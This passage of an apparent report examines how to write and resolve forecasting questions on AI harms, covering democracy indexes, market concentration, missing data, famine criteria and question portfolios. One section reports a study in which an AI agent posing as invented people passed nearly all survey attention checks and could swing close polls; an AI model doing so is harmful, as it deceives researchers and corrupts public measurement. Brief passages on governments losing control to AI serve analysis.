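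Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues tested this more directly in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (2025) by surveying 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide. About half of the experts, chosen at random, answered a question about the global trend before one about their own country. If global pessimism affects local judgements, this group should have been gloomier about their own countries. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), its average was 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.11 to +0.02, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

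The experts also rated the trend in their country's restaurants. Those who had first thought about global democracy were significantly more pessimistic about restaurants, at 0.63 against 0.71. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can keep their mood out of judgments about their own subject. That is reasonable, but the interval for democracy is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for restaurants. One survey question is also a poor substitute for ten years of bad news. The experiment makes a large bias less likely but doesn't rule out a small one that grows over time.

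A small bias wouldn't explain a fall like the American one, but it could decide a question with a cut-off close to the current score. Using all three indexes helps less than it seems to, because their experts follow much of the same news. It would be better to pair a score with events that anyone can check, such as those in the U.S. Democracy Threat Index.

### Counting autocracies among the largest economies

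In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents to LEAP, its regular survey of AI experts, how many of the world's ten largest economies EIU would classify as authoritarian. EIU currently classifies two that way, China and Russia. The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected roughly the same number through 2040.

LEAP also asked for forecasts that assumed rapid AI progress. Under that assumption, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that the count would reach four or more by 2040, and a 5% chance that it would reach five or more. Those who expected higher counts argued that AI would improve the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression.

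The question is easy to resolve as long as EIU keeps publishing, but only extreme changes would affect the answer. EIU classifies a country as authoritarian at a score of 4 or lower, and the United States scores 7.65. If the American score fell by 0.2 every year, as it did in 2025, it would reach 4.65 in 2040 and the count would still be two. The largest fall anywhere in 2025 was Guinea-Bissau's 0.66, after a military takeover. A forecaster could therefore expect serious decline in all eight remaining countries and still give a low forecast.

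The count can also change without any country becoming more or less democratic. If Russia's economy dropped out of the top ten and a democracy replaced it, the count would fall to one. Fixing the list of countries in advance would prevent this. Asking forecasters for each country's score in 2040, as well as the count, would show how much decline they expect in countries that stay above the cut-off.

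### Measuring concentration in a market

Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10, it is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same score, which is 3.3 here. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the biggest firm accounts for 40% of sales but more than half of the index.

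Under the merger guidelines that the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission adopted in 2023, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. The agencies presume that a merger will harm competition if it leaves the index above that level and raises it by more than 100 points. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, the index would rise by 30² − 20² − 10² = 400. The previous guidelines, from 2010, set the threshold for high concentration at 2,500. A market at 2,000 therefore became "highly concentrated" in 2023 without any change in its firms, so a forecasting question should specify a number rather than rely on the label.

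Defining the market is harder than calculating the index. The table shows four invented AI companies, which have the same revenue shares as before.

| What the shares measure | A | B | C | D | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 3,000 |
| Users | 70 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 5,250 |
| Computing power | 30 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 2,650 |
| Capability, by benchmark scores of 90, 88, 85 and 80 | 26 | 26 | 25 | 23 | About 2,500 |
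| Capability, if only the best model counts | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

Company A might have many users because it gives its product away, while Company B earns more from each customer. Capability is the most awkward measure because it doesn't naturally divide into shares. A two-point lead on a benchmark could be trivial, or it could mean that one company can do something nobody else can. It would be better to ask how many companies have a model that matches the best one from six months earlier.

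The market's boundary matters as much as the unit. If the market were widened to all business software, and the four companies' products made up a tenth of it, each share would be a tenth as large and their combined contribution to the index would fall from 3,000 to 30.

AI chips are a clearer case because one firm's share can be enough to settle the question. In 2024, analysts commonly estimated that Nvidia made 80% or more of all AI chip sales. A share of 80% alone adds 6,400 points to the index, so the total was far above 1,800 however the other firms divided the rest. But these estimates cover only sales. Google designs its own AI chips and uses many of them itself, so Nvidia's share of all AI chips in use is lower. Official statistics don't help much because the US Census Bureau, which measures concentration in many industries, runs its economic census only every five years and groups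 AI chips with other semiconductors.

Company valuations are easier to look up than market shares, and LEAP has included questions about them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But valuations are a poor substitute, because a company in a growing market can become more valuable while losing market share.

### Power that market shares leave out

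Suppose companies A, B and C all buy their chips from one supplier, while D makes its own. All four compete for customers, but the supplier could stop A, B and C from expanding. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) can reflect this if the calculation groups companies by whom they depend on.

| How the companies are grouped | Shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Each company separately | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 |
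| By controlling owner, if one investor controls B and C | 50, 40, 10 | 4,200 |
| By chip supplier, if A, B and C share one | 90, 10 | 8,200 |
| By government, if all four are in one country | 100 | 10,000 |

Ownership is rarely as simple as in the second row. Google develops its own AI models and also owns a minority stake in Anthropic, which gives it a financial interest in a rival's profits but not full control of that rival. Economists have a modified HHI that gives partial weight to such stakes, but its results depend on how much influence they assume a minority shareholder has, which is often the point in dispute.

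The last row became less hypothetical on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Market shares had not reflected that power. LEAP had just asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's release on safety grounds, but the order didn't count because it came after the models' release. The question's criteria were clear, but they excluded one of the most striking uses of state power over AI so far.

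Democracy scores can miss the same relationships. A parliament could keep all its legal powers while every ministry relied on a model that one company could withdraw. Experts might lower the country's score once the company used this leverage, but before then they would have little evidence for doing so. If a government had private access to a more capable model than its opponents or courts could use, it would also gain power long before it broke any rule.

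### Did AI do it?

Neither measure isolates AI's effect. EIU attributes the American decline to cuts to the civil service, politically motivated firings, pardons and the misuse of federal law enforcement, all of which are possible without advanced AI. The HHI for AI companies can rise because of a merger, a bankruptcy or an export ban. Even when AI's economics cause the rise, it doesn't show that AI has made the wider economy more concentrated. Two firms could dominate AI while their products helped thousands of small shops compete with supermarkets.

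*AI-Amplified Democratic Backsliding* describes a pilot index that rates how vulnerable each country is to democratic backsliding that AI makes worse. Scores ranged from 28.6 for China to 86.2 for Denmark, with higher scores for more resilient countries. The top ten were all liberal democracies, so the index may largely duplicate ordinary democracy scores. It also measures only vulnerability to such backsliding, so a judge couldn't use it to decide whether any had occurred.

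A more promising approach is to look for the specific way AI could remove a check on power. EIU reports that experienced American prosecutors resigned rather than carry out investigations they considered improper. Such resignations hamper a government that needs prosecutors to prepare its cases. If an AI system could do that work, the government could carry on without the prosecutors, which is the loss of dependence on people that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

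### A pair of draft questions

The two questions below use this idea, together with a version of the HHI that groups computing power by who can switch it off.

| Part | Market question | Political question |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will control of AI computing power in the United States become more concentrated between 2028 and 2032? | Will American democracy decline between 2028 and 2032, with AI doing work that officials refused to do? |
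| Yes if | The HHI rises by at least 500 points. | V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index is at least 0.10 lower in 2032, and at least six of nine named judges find that the federal government used AI for work that officials had refused to do because they thought it illegal or improper. |
| Unit | Chips in data centres on 31 December, weighted by computing speed. Rented chips count for the company that can switch them off. Companies with the same controlling owner count as one. | The national score for each year. The judges consider only refusals between 2029 and 2032 that court records, official reports or sworn statements document. |
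| Source | A named research team, which estimates both years by the same method. | The V-Dem edition that first covers 2032, for both years, and one evidence file for all the judges. |
| Deadline | 31 December 2033 | 31 December 2033 |
| Fallback | The platform annuls the question if the team can't identify who controls at least 90% of the computing power in both years. | The platform annuls the question if V-Dem doesn't publish both scores or fewer than nine judges vote. |

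Both years have a presidential election, so V-Dem will have reassessed the same kind of vote in each. If the errors in the two scores were independent and as large as in 2025, an unchanged democracy would appear to fall by 0.10 about one time in ten. The judges' finding partly protects against that. Forecasters should also give the chance that both questions resolve Yes, because a country where a few companies control the computing power and the government no longer needs reluctant officials is more worrying than one with only one of these problems.

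Hidden ownership could still distort the answer to the market question. An estimate that treated the unidentified tenth of computing power as scattered among tiny firms would put the index about 100 points too low if a separate company secretly held it all, and 900 points too low if the holder was a company already known to have 40%. The question would also miss a company that needed less computing power because it had better algorithms, as well as any concentration that AI caused in other industries. Labour's share of income might reflect some of that wider concentration, but many other things affect it.

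The political question depends on somebody having refused an improper order. If a government replaced its prosecutors with AI before any of them received such an order, there would be no refusals for the judges to find. The question would also miss a legislature that stayed formally independent but relied on the executive's AI for its information. Resolving both questions Yes wouldn't show that the companies had helped the government, or that either change had made the other more likely. To find out, the judges would need the contracts between the companies and the government, which both sides might have good reasons to keep secret.

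## When the harm damages the data or the judges

Some harms would destroy the evidence needed to resolve a question, or stop anyone from collecting it, whereas a secret contract still exists. A ministry that hands its benefit decisions to an AI system may well dismiss the clerks who recorded which files a human had read. The records needed to resolve a question about human review would then stop at about the time the answer became Yes. The extreme case is a question on whether the world will end this year. A forecaster who says 1% doesn't risk a bad score, because the forecast will score well if the world survives, and nobody will be left to score it if the world ends.

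### How annulment hides harm

Suppose a platform has 100 questions, each about a different harm with a 20% chance of happening. It has to annul 60% of the questions where the harm happens, because the source has closed or nobody can agree on the facts, but only 5% of the others.

| | Harm happens | No harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Annulled | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Resolved | 8 | 76 | 84 |

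Only 8 of the 84 resolved questions are Yes, or 9.5%. Annulled questions earn no score, so a forecaster who reports q for every question expects a total penalty proportional to

0.08(1 − q)² + 0.76q².

This is smallest at q = 0.08 ÷ 0.84, which is again 9.5%. Someone who honestly reports 20% gets an average Brier score of 0.097 on the resolved questions, while someone who reports 9.5% gets 0.086. The Brier score is still a proper scoring rule, but it now rewards people for predicting whether the harm will happen and leave enough evidence to prove it, given that the question resolves at all. A calibration check wouldn't catch the problem, since forecasts of 9.5% would come true 9.5% of the time.

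Annulment does no damage to the forecast if it is equally common in both kinds of world. If the platform annulled 60% of all the questions, 8 of the remaining 40 would be Yes and the best forecast would still be 20%. The bias depends on the ratio between the two chances of resolving:

odds among resolved questions = true odds × (chance of resolving if the harm happens ÷ chance of resolving if it doesn't).

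Here that is 0.25 × 0.40 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.105, which converts back to a probability of 9.5%. A reader who knew both rates could undo the bias, but nobody knows them in advance for a harm that hasn't happened before.

The bias can also run the other way. Metaculus warns against questions that have no clear way to resolve No, and so can realistically only resolve Yes or be annulled. Forecasters get the best score on such a question by predicting nearly 100%, whatever they believe.

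### The American jobs figures of 2025

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that the United States had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000 (ANI, *Trump fires Bureau of Labor Statistics Commissioner, citing rigged jobs' numbers*). Hours later President Trump fired the Bureau's head, Erika McEntarfer, and called the numbers "rigged". He gave no evidence (Camino Gonzalez, 2025, *Trump fires labor data chief over disappointing jobs report*).

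Firing one commissioner doesn't make the Bureau of Labor Statistics' data false. EPI's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* points out that the Bureau works without direction from the Labor Department and that most of its staff are career civil servants. Ten months after the firing, *Federal Statistics* (2026), from Congress's audit office, GAO, found that experts on jobs data thought the jobs report generally met users' needs, and that their worries were about large revisions and falling response rates. But the firing was a reaction to bad news, and question writers should fear that kind of interference most because it becomes more likely as the harm gets worse. Even an unaltered series is less useful once many forecasters suspect it, since some of them will start forecasting the interference instead of the economy.

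A government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November caused the second disruption. The Bureau couldn't survey households in October, so it cancelled that month's unemployment rate. It also published no October figure for the consumer price index. Until then, it had published the unemployment rate every month since January 1948 and the price index every month since January 1921 (O'Trakoun, 2025, *Phantom Figures*). It could still count October's payroll jobs, because firms could supply their records later. Even McEntarfer, who had more reason than most people to suspect a conspiracy, posted that there was "No conspiracy here, folks" (Associated Press, 2025, *Labor Department won't release full October jobs report*).

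The October gap did forecasters little harm because its cause had almost nothing to do with unemployment. Falling response rates get less news coverage but could do more harm. The household survey contacts about 60,000 households a month. In November 2025 only 64% responded, the lowest rate in recent history, according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys*. A summary on Bubbles puts the rate at almost 90% ten years earlier.

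Losing that many answers raises the random error by only about a fifth. The greater danger is that the people who stop answering differ from those who continue. Suppose 6% of the labour force is really unemployed, and that 66% of workers respond but only 50% of the unemployed do. The measured rate is then

(0.06 × 0.50) ÷ (0.06 × 0.50 + 0.94 × 0.66) = 4.6%.

This is the same problem as annulment, except that households drop out instead of questions. Statisticians adjust for age, sex and other things they know about the population, which removes some of the error. They can't fully adjust for unemployment, because they use the survey to measure it.

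### What the platforms did about the missing month

Kalshi had changed its rules for shutdowns two years earlier. Its contracts on official statistics settled No if no figure had appeared by the final deadline. Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.6 Amendment Regarding Contracts whose Source Agencies may be affected* (2023), a filing to its regulator, extended that deadline until the figure appears or six months after the shutdown ends, whichever comes first. Some members objected that the contract terms plainly required a No and that Kalshi had never intervened over late data before. Kalshi kept the change, and Robinhood's *CPI in October* shows the same clause in a contract on inflation in October 2026.

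Waiting helps when a figure is late, but not when nobody collected it. Under the filing's wording, a contract on a figure that was never collected still settles No, only later. That result isn't neutral, because if the unemployment figure were missing, a contract on unemployment above 5% and another on unemployment below 5% would both settle No.

Kalshi also distinguished accidents from choices. It thought that if an awards show moved its date to get better ratings, the contract should probably settle No, because the organisers had chosen to move it. By that reasoning, a government deliberately withholding an embarrassing number would also count as a choice, and the shutdown clause wouldn't cover it. However, Kalshi has a more general power to change a contract's terms when its source becomes unreliable.

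When a figure was missing, Polymarket usually used the most recent one. Its question on unemployment in November 2025, copied in Accrue's *November unemployment rate*, would have used the last available month if no figure had appeared by the next scheduled release. This is sensible for one missing month, since unemployment rarely changes much that quickly, but it is a bad rule for a series that stops because conditions have changed. If a welfare agency reported that humans had read 80% of its files in 2030 and then closed its statistics office, the rule would resolve every later question about that share at 80%.

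Other questions had no rule for missing data. Struct's *Will annual inflation increase by 3.0% in October* reproduces Polymarket's criteria, which don't cover a month without an inflation report. October turned out not to have one. Traders still priced 3.0%, which had been September's figure, at 99.9 cents on the dollar. They were evidently forecasting how Polymarket would resolve the question without a rule. Good Judgment Open's *For which month will the US next report the civilian unemployment rate* (2025) has careful rules on which revision of each month's figure counts, but none for a month without a figure.

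When a question asks whether a figure will cross a threshold in any month, a missing month can hide a crossing but can't produce one, so every gap makes the question a little more likely to resolve as "nothing happened". *What will happen next in 2025 with regard to the 12-month percentage* (erikbays, 2025), a Good Judgment Open question, asked whether core inflation would reach 4.1% or fall to 2.5% for any month of 2025. It resolved as neither having happened, which was almost certainly right, since the crowd had put 94% on that answer and nothing suggested an extreme figure for October, the missing month.

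### How famine monitors judge with missing evidence

Humanitarian agencies have faced a harsher version of this problem for two decades. War and siege cause famines, and they also keep out the people who would weigh the children and count the graves. The agencies' shared standard is the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), under which an area is in famine if it meets three conditions:

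- At least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished by weight for height, or at least 15% by the circumference of the upper arm.
- At least two people in every 10,000 die each day from hunger, or from hunger combined with disease. For children under five the level is four in 10,000.

In a city of 500,000, the death threshold is 100 deaths a day. It is usually the hardest of the three to confirm, because hospitals and registries stop working and families bury their dead at home.

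The IPC therefore has two grades of evidence. Famine with "solid evidence" needs clear evidence on all three conditions. Famine with "reasonable evidence" needs clear evidence on two, provided that analysts can reasonably infer the third. The Famine Review Committee, a small group of independent specialists, checks an analysis that points to famine before the IPC publishes the classification.

The second grade makes a large difference. Suppose that in a real famine each condition has a 60% chance of leaving clear evidence, independently of the others. Investigators would have clear evidence on all three only 0.6³ ≈ 22% of the time, but on at least two 65% of the time. The second grade also raises the risk of false alarms, since the third condition rests on judgement.

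In June 2024 the committee declined to endorse an analysis by FEWS NET, an American-funded early-warning network, that had found famine likely in northern Gaza, because it thought the evidence was too uncertain. In August 2025 it found famine, with reasonable evidence, in the Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City. Most of the dispute was about missing data. The committee had arm measurements instead of weights and heights, and the systems for recording deaths had largely collapsed, so it had to infer that deaths had passed the threshold. Israel's government rejected the finding and accused the IPC of lowering its standards by using the 15% level. The IPC replied that it hadn't changed them.

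A forecasting question on whether the IPC would classify famine in Gaza that year would have easily resolved Yes, even though the two sides still disagreed about the facts. This was possible because anyone could use the published rules to check which conditions were measured and which were inferred.

But they can't force anyone to cooperate. Sudan's government suspended its participation in the IPC in December 2024, just before a report that famine had spread there. FEWS NET went offline for months in 2025 after the United States froze foreign aid. A question that depended on either would have needed another source.

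The same structure could work for the ministry's benefit decisions. The three conditions might be that humans read fewer than 10% of files, that fewer than 1% of appeals succeed, and that officials can't explain most decisions in a random sample. Judges could rule that oversight had been lost if they had clear evidence for two conditions and a written argument about the third. These thresholds would be much more arbitrary than the IPC's, which draw on past famines.

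### Surveys that AI answers

AI can also damage surveys directly. The political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answers online questionnaires as an invented person. He reported in *PNAS* in November 2025 that it passed 99.8% of the attention checks researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents. He also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses, at about five cents each, would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election. Those polls were very close, and the same number of fakes would barely affect a result of 70% to 30%. A forecasting question is similarly vulnerable when its threshold is near the current value.

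AI can also distort survey results without paid fraud. Suppose a yearly survey asks people whether they let AI make their everyday decisions. If 30% do, but half of them also let the AI fill in the survey and it ticks "No", the survey finds 15%. The people who have given up the most control are the most likely to delegate the survey, so the measured harm could fall while the real harm grew.

The official household survey is better protected because the Census Bureau chooses the households, so strangers can't flood it with responses. GAO reports that the Bureau plans to let people answer online from 2027 to raise response rates and cut costs. That might bring back households that have stopped answering, but it would also make it easier to have an AI assistant fill in the form. The Bureau could interview a random part of the sample in person and compare the answers, but that would add back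 some of the expense the online option is meant to reduce.

### Judges who are harder to keep

The budget panel proposed earlier has nine judges and one reserve for each of their three professions, and the question is annulled if fewer than nine can vote. If each of the twelve people has a 95% chance of being available, annulment happens only 4% of the time. But in a country whose ministers have lost control to AI systems, some of the judges may by then work for the companies that supply those systems, and others may be afraid to speak. If that lowers each person's availability to 80%, the chance of annulment rises to 45%. A forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance of lost control would then do best to report about 20%, even if the judges never make a mistake.

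A better rule would let all available judges vote, as long as at least seven of the twelve remain, and require two-thirds of their votes for a Yes. If each judge has an 80% chance of being available, the chance of annulment falls to about 2%, though it would be higher if a single threat or job offer reached several judges at once. Another drawback is that one profession could dominate a depleted panel.

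Judges who stay may still rely on AI to read the evidence. By 2033 the file for a question like this could run to thousands of pages, and at least one judge would probably ask an AI system for a summary. If all nine use the same system, an omission in its summary misleads the whole panel, and the system's developer may have an interest in the verdict. The platform could have each judge read a short core file and record a vote before using any AI, then give different judges different systems for the rest of the file. This would take longer, but it would also show how many votes changed after the judges used AI, and the platform should publish that number.

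A weakness of the hospital audit drafted earlier is that a hospital can refuse the second audit, which removes it from both averages. Suppose all twenty hospitals start with an oversight score of 0.70, six of them fall to 0.30, and four of those six refuse. The remaining sixteen average 0.65, a fall of 0.05, so the question resolves No. With all twenty, the average would have been 0.58 and the question would have resolved Yes. Counting a refusal as zero would fix this and give hospitals a reason to cooperate, but it would be unfair to a hospital that refused because of a flood or a strike. A compromise is to give refusers the lowest score any audited hospital received.

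The judges' standards may also weaken as people get used to a change. Besides testing the panel on invented cases, the platform could archive the real evidence from the starting year and have the 2033 judges assess both years' files in random order, with dates removed. If they find a loss of control in two of ten old files and six of ten new ones, a change in their standards can't explain the difference, since the same people judged both sets. Hiding the year is hard, because the name of an AI system may reveal it. Old files may also contain personal data that the platform would have to protect for years.

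### Keeping the question alive

Using more than one source protects a question against lost data only if the sources don't all depend on the same survey. *More than Missing Data* (Miller and Pitts, 2026) reports that the Atlanta Fed had to stop publishing both its Wage Growth Tracker and its Jobs Calculator during the shutdown because both use the household survey. Metaculus's forecasts for individual occupations likewise rely on one BLS dataset, so if it ended, all of those questions would become hard to resolve.

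Independent substitutes tend to measure something slightly different. O'Trakoun tried to fill the October gap with the share of insured workers who were claiming unemployment benefits. This share had moved with the unemployment rate in the past, but in late 2025 it stayed flat at 1.3% while unemployment rose. It misses new workers, who often don't yet qualify for benefits, and the longest-unemployed, who have used theirs up. Missing new workers is a serious problem for AI questions, since the Stanford study found the clearest job losses among people at the start of their careers. A substitute is still worth naming, preferably one that has overlapped with the original series for several years, so that forecasters can measure how much the two differ.

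Resolving part of a question early protects that part from a later loss of data or judges. A data source with a 5% chance of closing each year has an 86% chance of lasting three years but only a 60% chance of lasting ten. A platform that asks for yearly values as well as the ten-year result can score the early years even if the source later closes. But those scores mostly measure how well people predict the years before a slow harm becomes large, and people who do that well may be no better than others at predicting the tenth year.

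As a last resort, the platform can treat the loss of the data as an answer. These are the results for the same 100 questions under different rules.

| If the evidence is missing | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| Annul the question | 9.5% Yes |
| Resolve No | 8% Yes |
| Resolve Yes | 24% Yes |
| Resolve "Unknown", as a third answer | 8% Yes, 76% No, 16% Unknown |

With the third answer, every question counts towards the score and forecasters have no reason to report probabilities they don't believe. A reader can also see that the chance of harm lies somewhere between 8% and 24%. The forecast can't narrow that range. A government told "16% Unknown" might reasonably ask the forecasters what they suspect, but nobody could ever score their answers.

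Forecasters have already tried standalone questions about missing data. In Manifold's *CPI data released for October 2025*, traders gave a 10% chance that the BLS would release its October inflation data by the end of January. Polymarket asked whether another inflation report would miss its date before 2027, and Accrue's *BLS delays another CPI release before 2027* shows about $40,000 of trading. The Polymarket question resolves Yes as soon as the White House or the BLS announces a delay, so an official who could cause a delay, or who heard about one early, could profit by betting on it. For a data series that a few people control, a tournament with small prizes would be safer than a real-money market.

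The draft question on American employment up to 2044 needs these repairs as much as any other. Its fallback voids the whole question if no official survey remains, but it would be a bad sign in itself if the government had stopped counting the country's workers. A better version would take the following steps in order.

| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | Use the official household survey. If up to three months of a year are missing, average the others. |
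| 2 | If more are missing, or fewer than 40% of households responded over the year, use the number of people with wages in the tax records, adjusted by the average gap between the two series from 2026 to 2030. |
| 3 | If the tax records are unavailable too, at least five of nine economists, named in advance, may agree on an answer from any remaining evidence. They publish their reasons. |
| 4 | If they can't, the question resolves "Unknown", and the platform scores it. |

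The 40% threshold in the second step is arbitrary, and tax records miss undeclared work, which might become more common if regular jobs disappeared. Choosing an imperfect substitute in 2026 is still better than choosing one in 2045, when people will know which answer each substitute gives.

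## Checking what a set of questions leaves out

Fallback rules help only with questions that somebody has already written, not with harms that nobody has asked about. In forecasting, streetlight bias is the tendency to ask about what is easy to settle instead of what matters most. The name comes from an old joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he dropped them somewhere else. This bias can distort a question portfolio (all the questions that a platform, tournament or study asks on a subject) even when every question in it is well written.

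Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters, calls the underlying problem the trade-off between rigour and relevance. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum faced it in 2014 while building a system to forecast mass atrocities. Its staff wanted to know whether the conflict in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo was easing, but "easing" was too vague to score, so they asked whether the leader of any of four named militias would surrender that year. Forecasters put the chance at 34%. A specialist on the region had suggested surrenders as a telling sign that the conflict was easing, but a leader might surrender after a private quarrel, and the fighting could die down without any surrender.

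Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend combining questions that are easy to settle but of doubtful relevance with questions that are plainly relevant but hard to settle. They don't expect any one question to avoid this trade-off. In practice, several pressures push sets of questions towards the easy ones.

### Why easy questions win

The work needed to settle a question is one pressure on which questions get asked. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that careful resolution by hand took an average of 13 minutes per question. If nine judges each spent an eight-hour day on the file about a ministry's budget, that question would take as much work as about 330 ordinary ones. Disputes take even more work. After the dispute over the Iran peace deal, Polymarket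 had good reason to prefer questions that anyone can settle by looking up a number.

Finding out who forecasts well also requires many outcomes. Suppose events happen 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. Their expected Brier scores differ by only 0.01, and luck on a single question typically shifts the difference by about 0.09. It would take roughly 340 independent questions for the gap to be twice its typical error. Few sponsors will wait until 2040 for that many answers, so most choose questions that close within months. Prizes have the same effect, because a tournament that pays winners in December can only count questions resolved by then.

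Automated question writing can turn these preferences into an explicit filter. Bosse and colleagues, at the forecasting company FutureSearch, gave AI agents 2,500 starting texts, mostly recent news articles, and got 14,073 draft questions. They kept a draft only if other AI agents rated it "great" for both quality and lack of ambiguity, and were very certain that an AI agent could resolve it. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions remained, about 11% of the drafts. All of them were due to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025, although a fifth of the starting texts were about company revenues in 2030 and 2035.

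The results are good by ordinary standards. An estimated 4% of the questions needed annulment, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus. The largest topics were regulation, American government policy, markets and international security. None of the twelve topic labels was about work, public knowledge or human control of institutions, though the labels are broad enough that a few questions could still cover those subjects.

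The paper doesn't report which subjects the filter removed, but invented numbers show how strong the effect could be. Suppose a fifth of the drafts were about slow changes, and 2% of those passed, compared with 13% of the drafts about dated events. About 11% would pass overall, as in the real exercise, but slow changes would make up less than 4% of the final set. This would do little harm in Bosse and colleagues' test of AI forecasters, but it would matter if a platform used the same filter to decide which dangers the public heard about. A platform can lower its annulment rate by avoiding difficult subjects as well as by writing better questions.

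Which questions get asked depends on what bettors find entertaining as well as on what is easy to settle, and slow harms are at a disadvantage on both counts. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) finds that sports make up roughly 90% of trading on Kalshi, and that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% on Polymarket. In 2021 Kalshi offered weekly questions on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, which were easy to settle and plainly important, but they attracted an average of only $8,000 each.

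### Three portfolios compared

The ninth wave of LEAP, the regular survey of AI experts and superforecasters, is the closest thing to a deliberate portfolio of questions on AI dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran it in May and June 2026 and published these headline results. The forecasts are the median expert's, and "slow" and "rapid" refer to AI progress by 2030.

| Question | Forecast | Design |
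|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years? | By 2100: 2% if slow, 10% if rapid | Event |
| Will anything cause a catastrophe of that size? | By 2100: 15% if rapid | Event |
| Will an AI-driven event kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050? | 62% | Event |
| When will the US, UK or EU restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds? | 50% by 2030 | Event |
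| How many of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian? | Four or more by 2040: about 25% if rapid | Count based on a democracy index |
| How much money will people report losing to cybercrime in 2031? | $46 billion if slow, $70 billion if rapid | Single indicator |

Four of the six questions are about events. The third has by far the lowest threshold for deaths, but it still requires a single event. If an AI system gave bad medical advice that killed a thousand people, each in a separate home, a judge might well find that no event had occurred.

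The cybercrime question is better suited to measuring a slow harm because the FBI publishes total reported losses every year. Those losses had already doubled between 2022 and 2025, from $10.3 billion to nearly $21 billion, but the total includes crimes that had nothing to do with AI. FRI partly addresses this with conditional forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress, which have the same limits as the conditional forecasts about jobs.

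For comparison, the Metaculus sample contains the 24 questions on one page of the site's AI listing in June 2026, in the order displayed. The real-money sample contains the 24 most traded questions that Polymarket had tagged as AI on 27 April 2026, as listed in Struct's *Ai Markets*. Both samples show what a visitor would have seen first, not a random selection, and less popular questions may cover more harms. The table groups the questions based on their titles.

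| Subject | LEAP risk wave | Metaculus | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, injuries or physical damage | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Losses to crime | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Jobs | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Political power | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Public knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human oversight of AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not directly about a harm | 1 | 20 | 24 |
| **Total** | 6 | 24 | 24 |

Of the nine questions about harm, six are about sudden events. The other three are the cybercrime total, the count of authoritarian countries, and a Metaculus question on employment. Someone else could reasonably classify a few questions differently. For example, Metaculus asked whether AI companies would be nationalised and whether they would help users recognise AI-generated content. These questions have some bearing on power and public knowledge, but they are about actions by a government or company and don't measure a harm.

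A question about a gradual harm can be worded so that it only detects a sudden one. The Metaculus employment question resolves Yes if employment in American finance and professional services falls by more than 1% in any single month before 2030, and forecasters gave this a 6% chance. If employment fell by 0.5% every month from July 2026 to the end of 2029, these industries would lose 19% of their jobs and the question would still resolve No.

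On Polymarket, 16 of the 24 questions were about which company would have the best AI model on a certain date. Six were about which company would be the largest in the world by market value, including one about Saudi Aramco, an oil company. The other two were about a model's test score and an American AI safety law. Twenty-two of the 24 had deadlines within about nine weeks, and eight closed three days after the sample was taken. Asterisk doubts that questions like these help anyone make a decision, partly because a popular source ranks models by public vote rather than by testing what they can do.

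### The counterexample of 93 questions

The table would look very different if the 93 questions in Metaculus' tournament on American jobs were added to its 24. Then 94 of the 117 questions, or 80%, would be about employment. The U.S. Democracy Threat Index has 39 more questions on another slow harm, although most of them aren't about AI. Forecasting platforms therefore don't ignore gradual change.

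The labour questions fit a narrower claim, that people ask questions where data already exist. Such data exist for jobs but not for clinicians' ability to catch an AI system's mistakes. Having many questions on one harm also doesn't make up for having none on another. Ninety-three forecasts about employment, for example, provide very little information about whether readers can still tell true stories from false ones.

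FRI's own surveys show a similar pattern. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes FRI's tenth LEAP wave, which was about AI's possible benefits. The questions cover deaths from three diseases, life expectancy, economic growth, the value people place on AI, and life satisfaction. All five are quantities that change gradually, whereas the wave on risks relied mostly on events. This is probably because governments and pollsters have long measured health, income and happiness.

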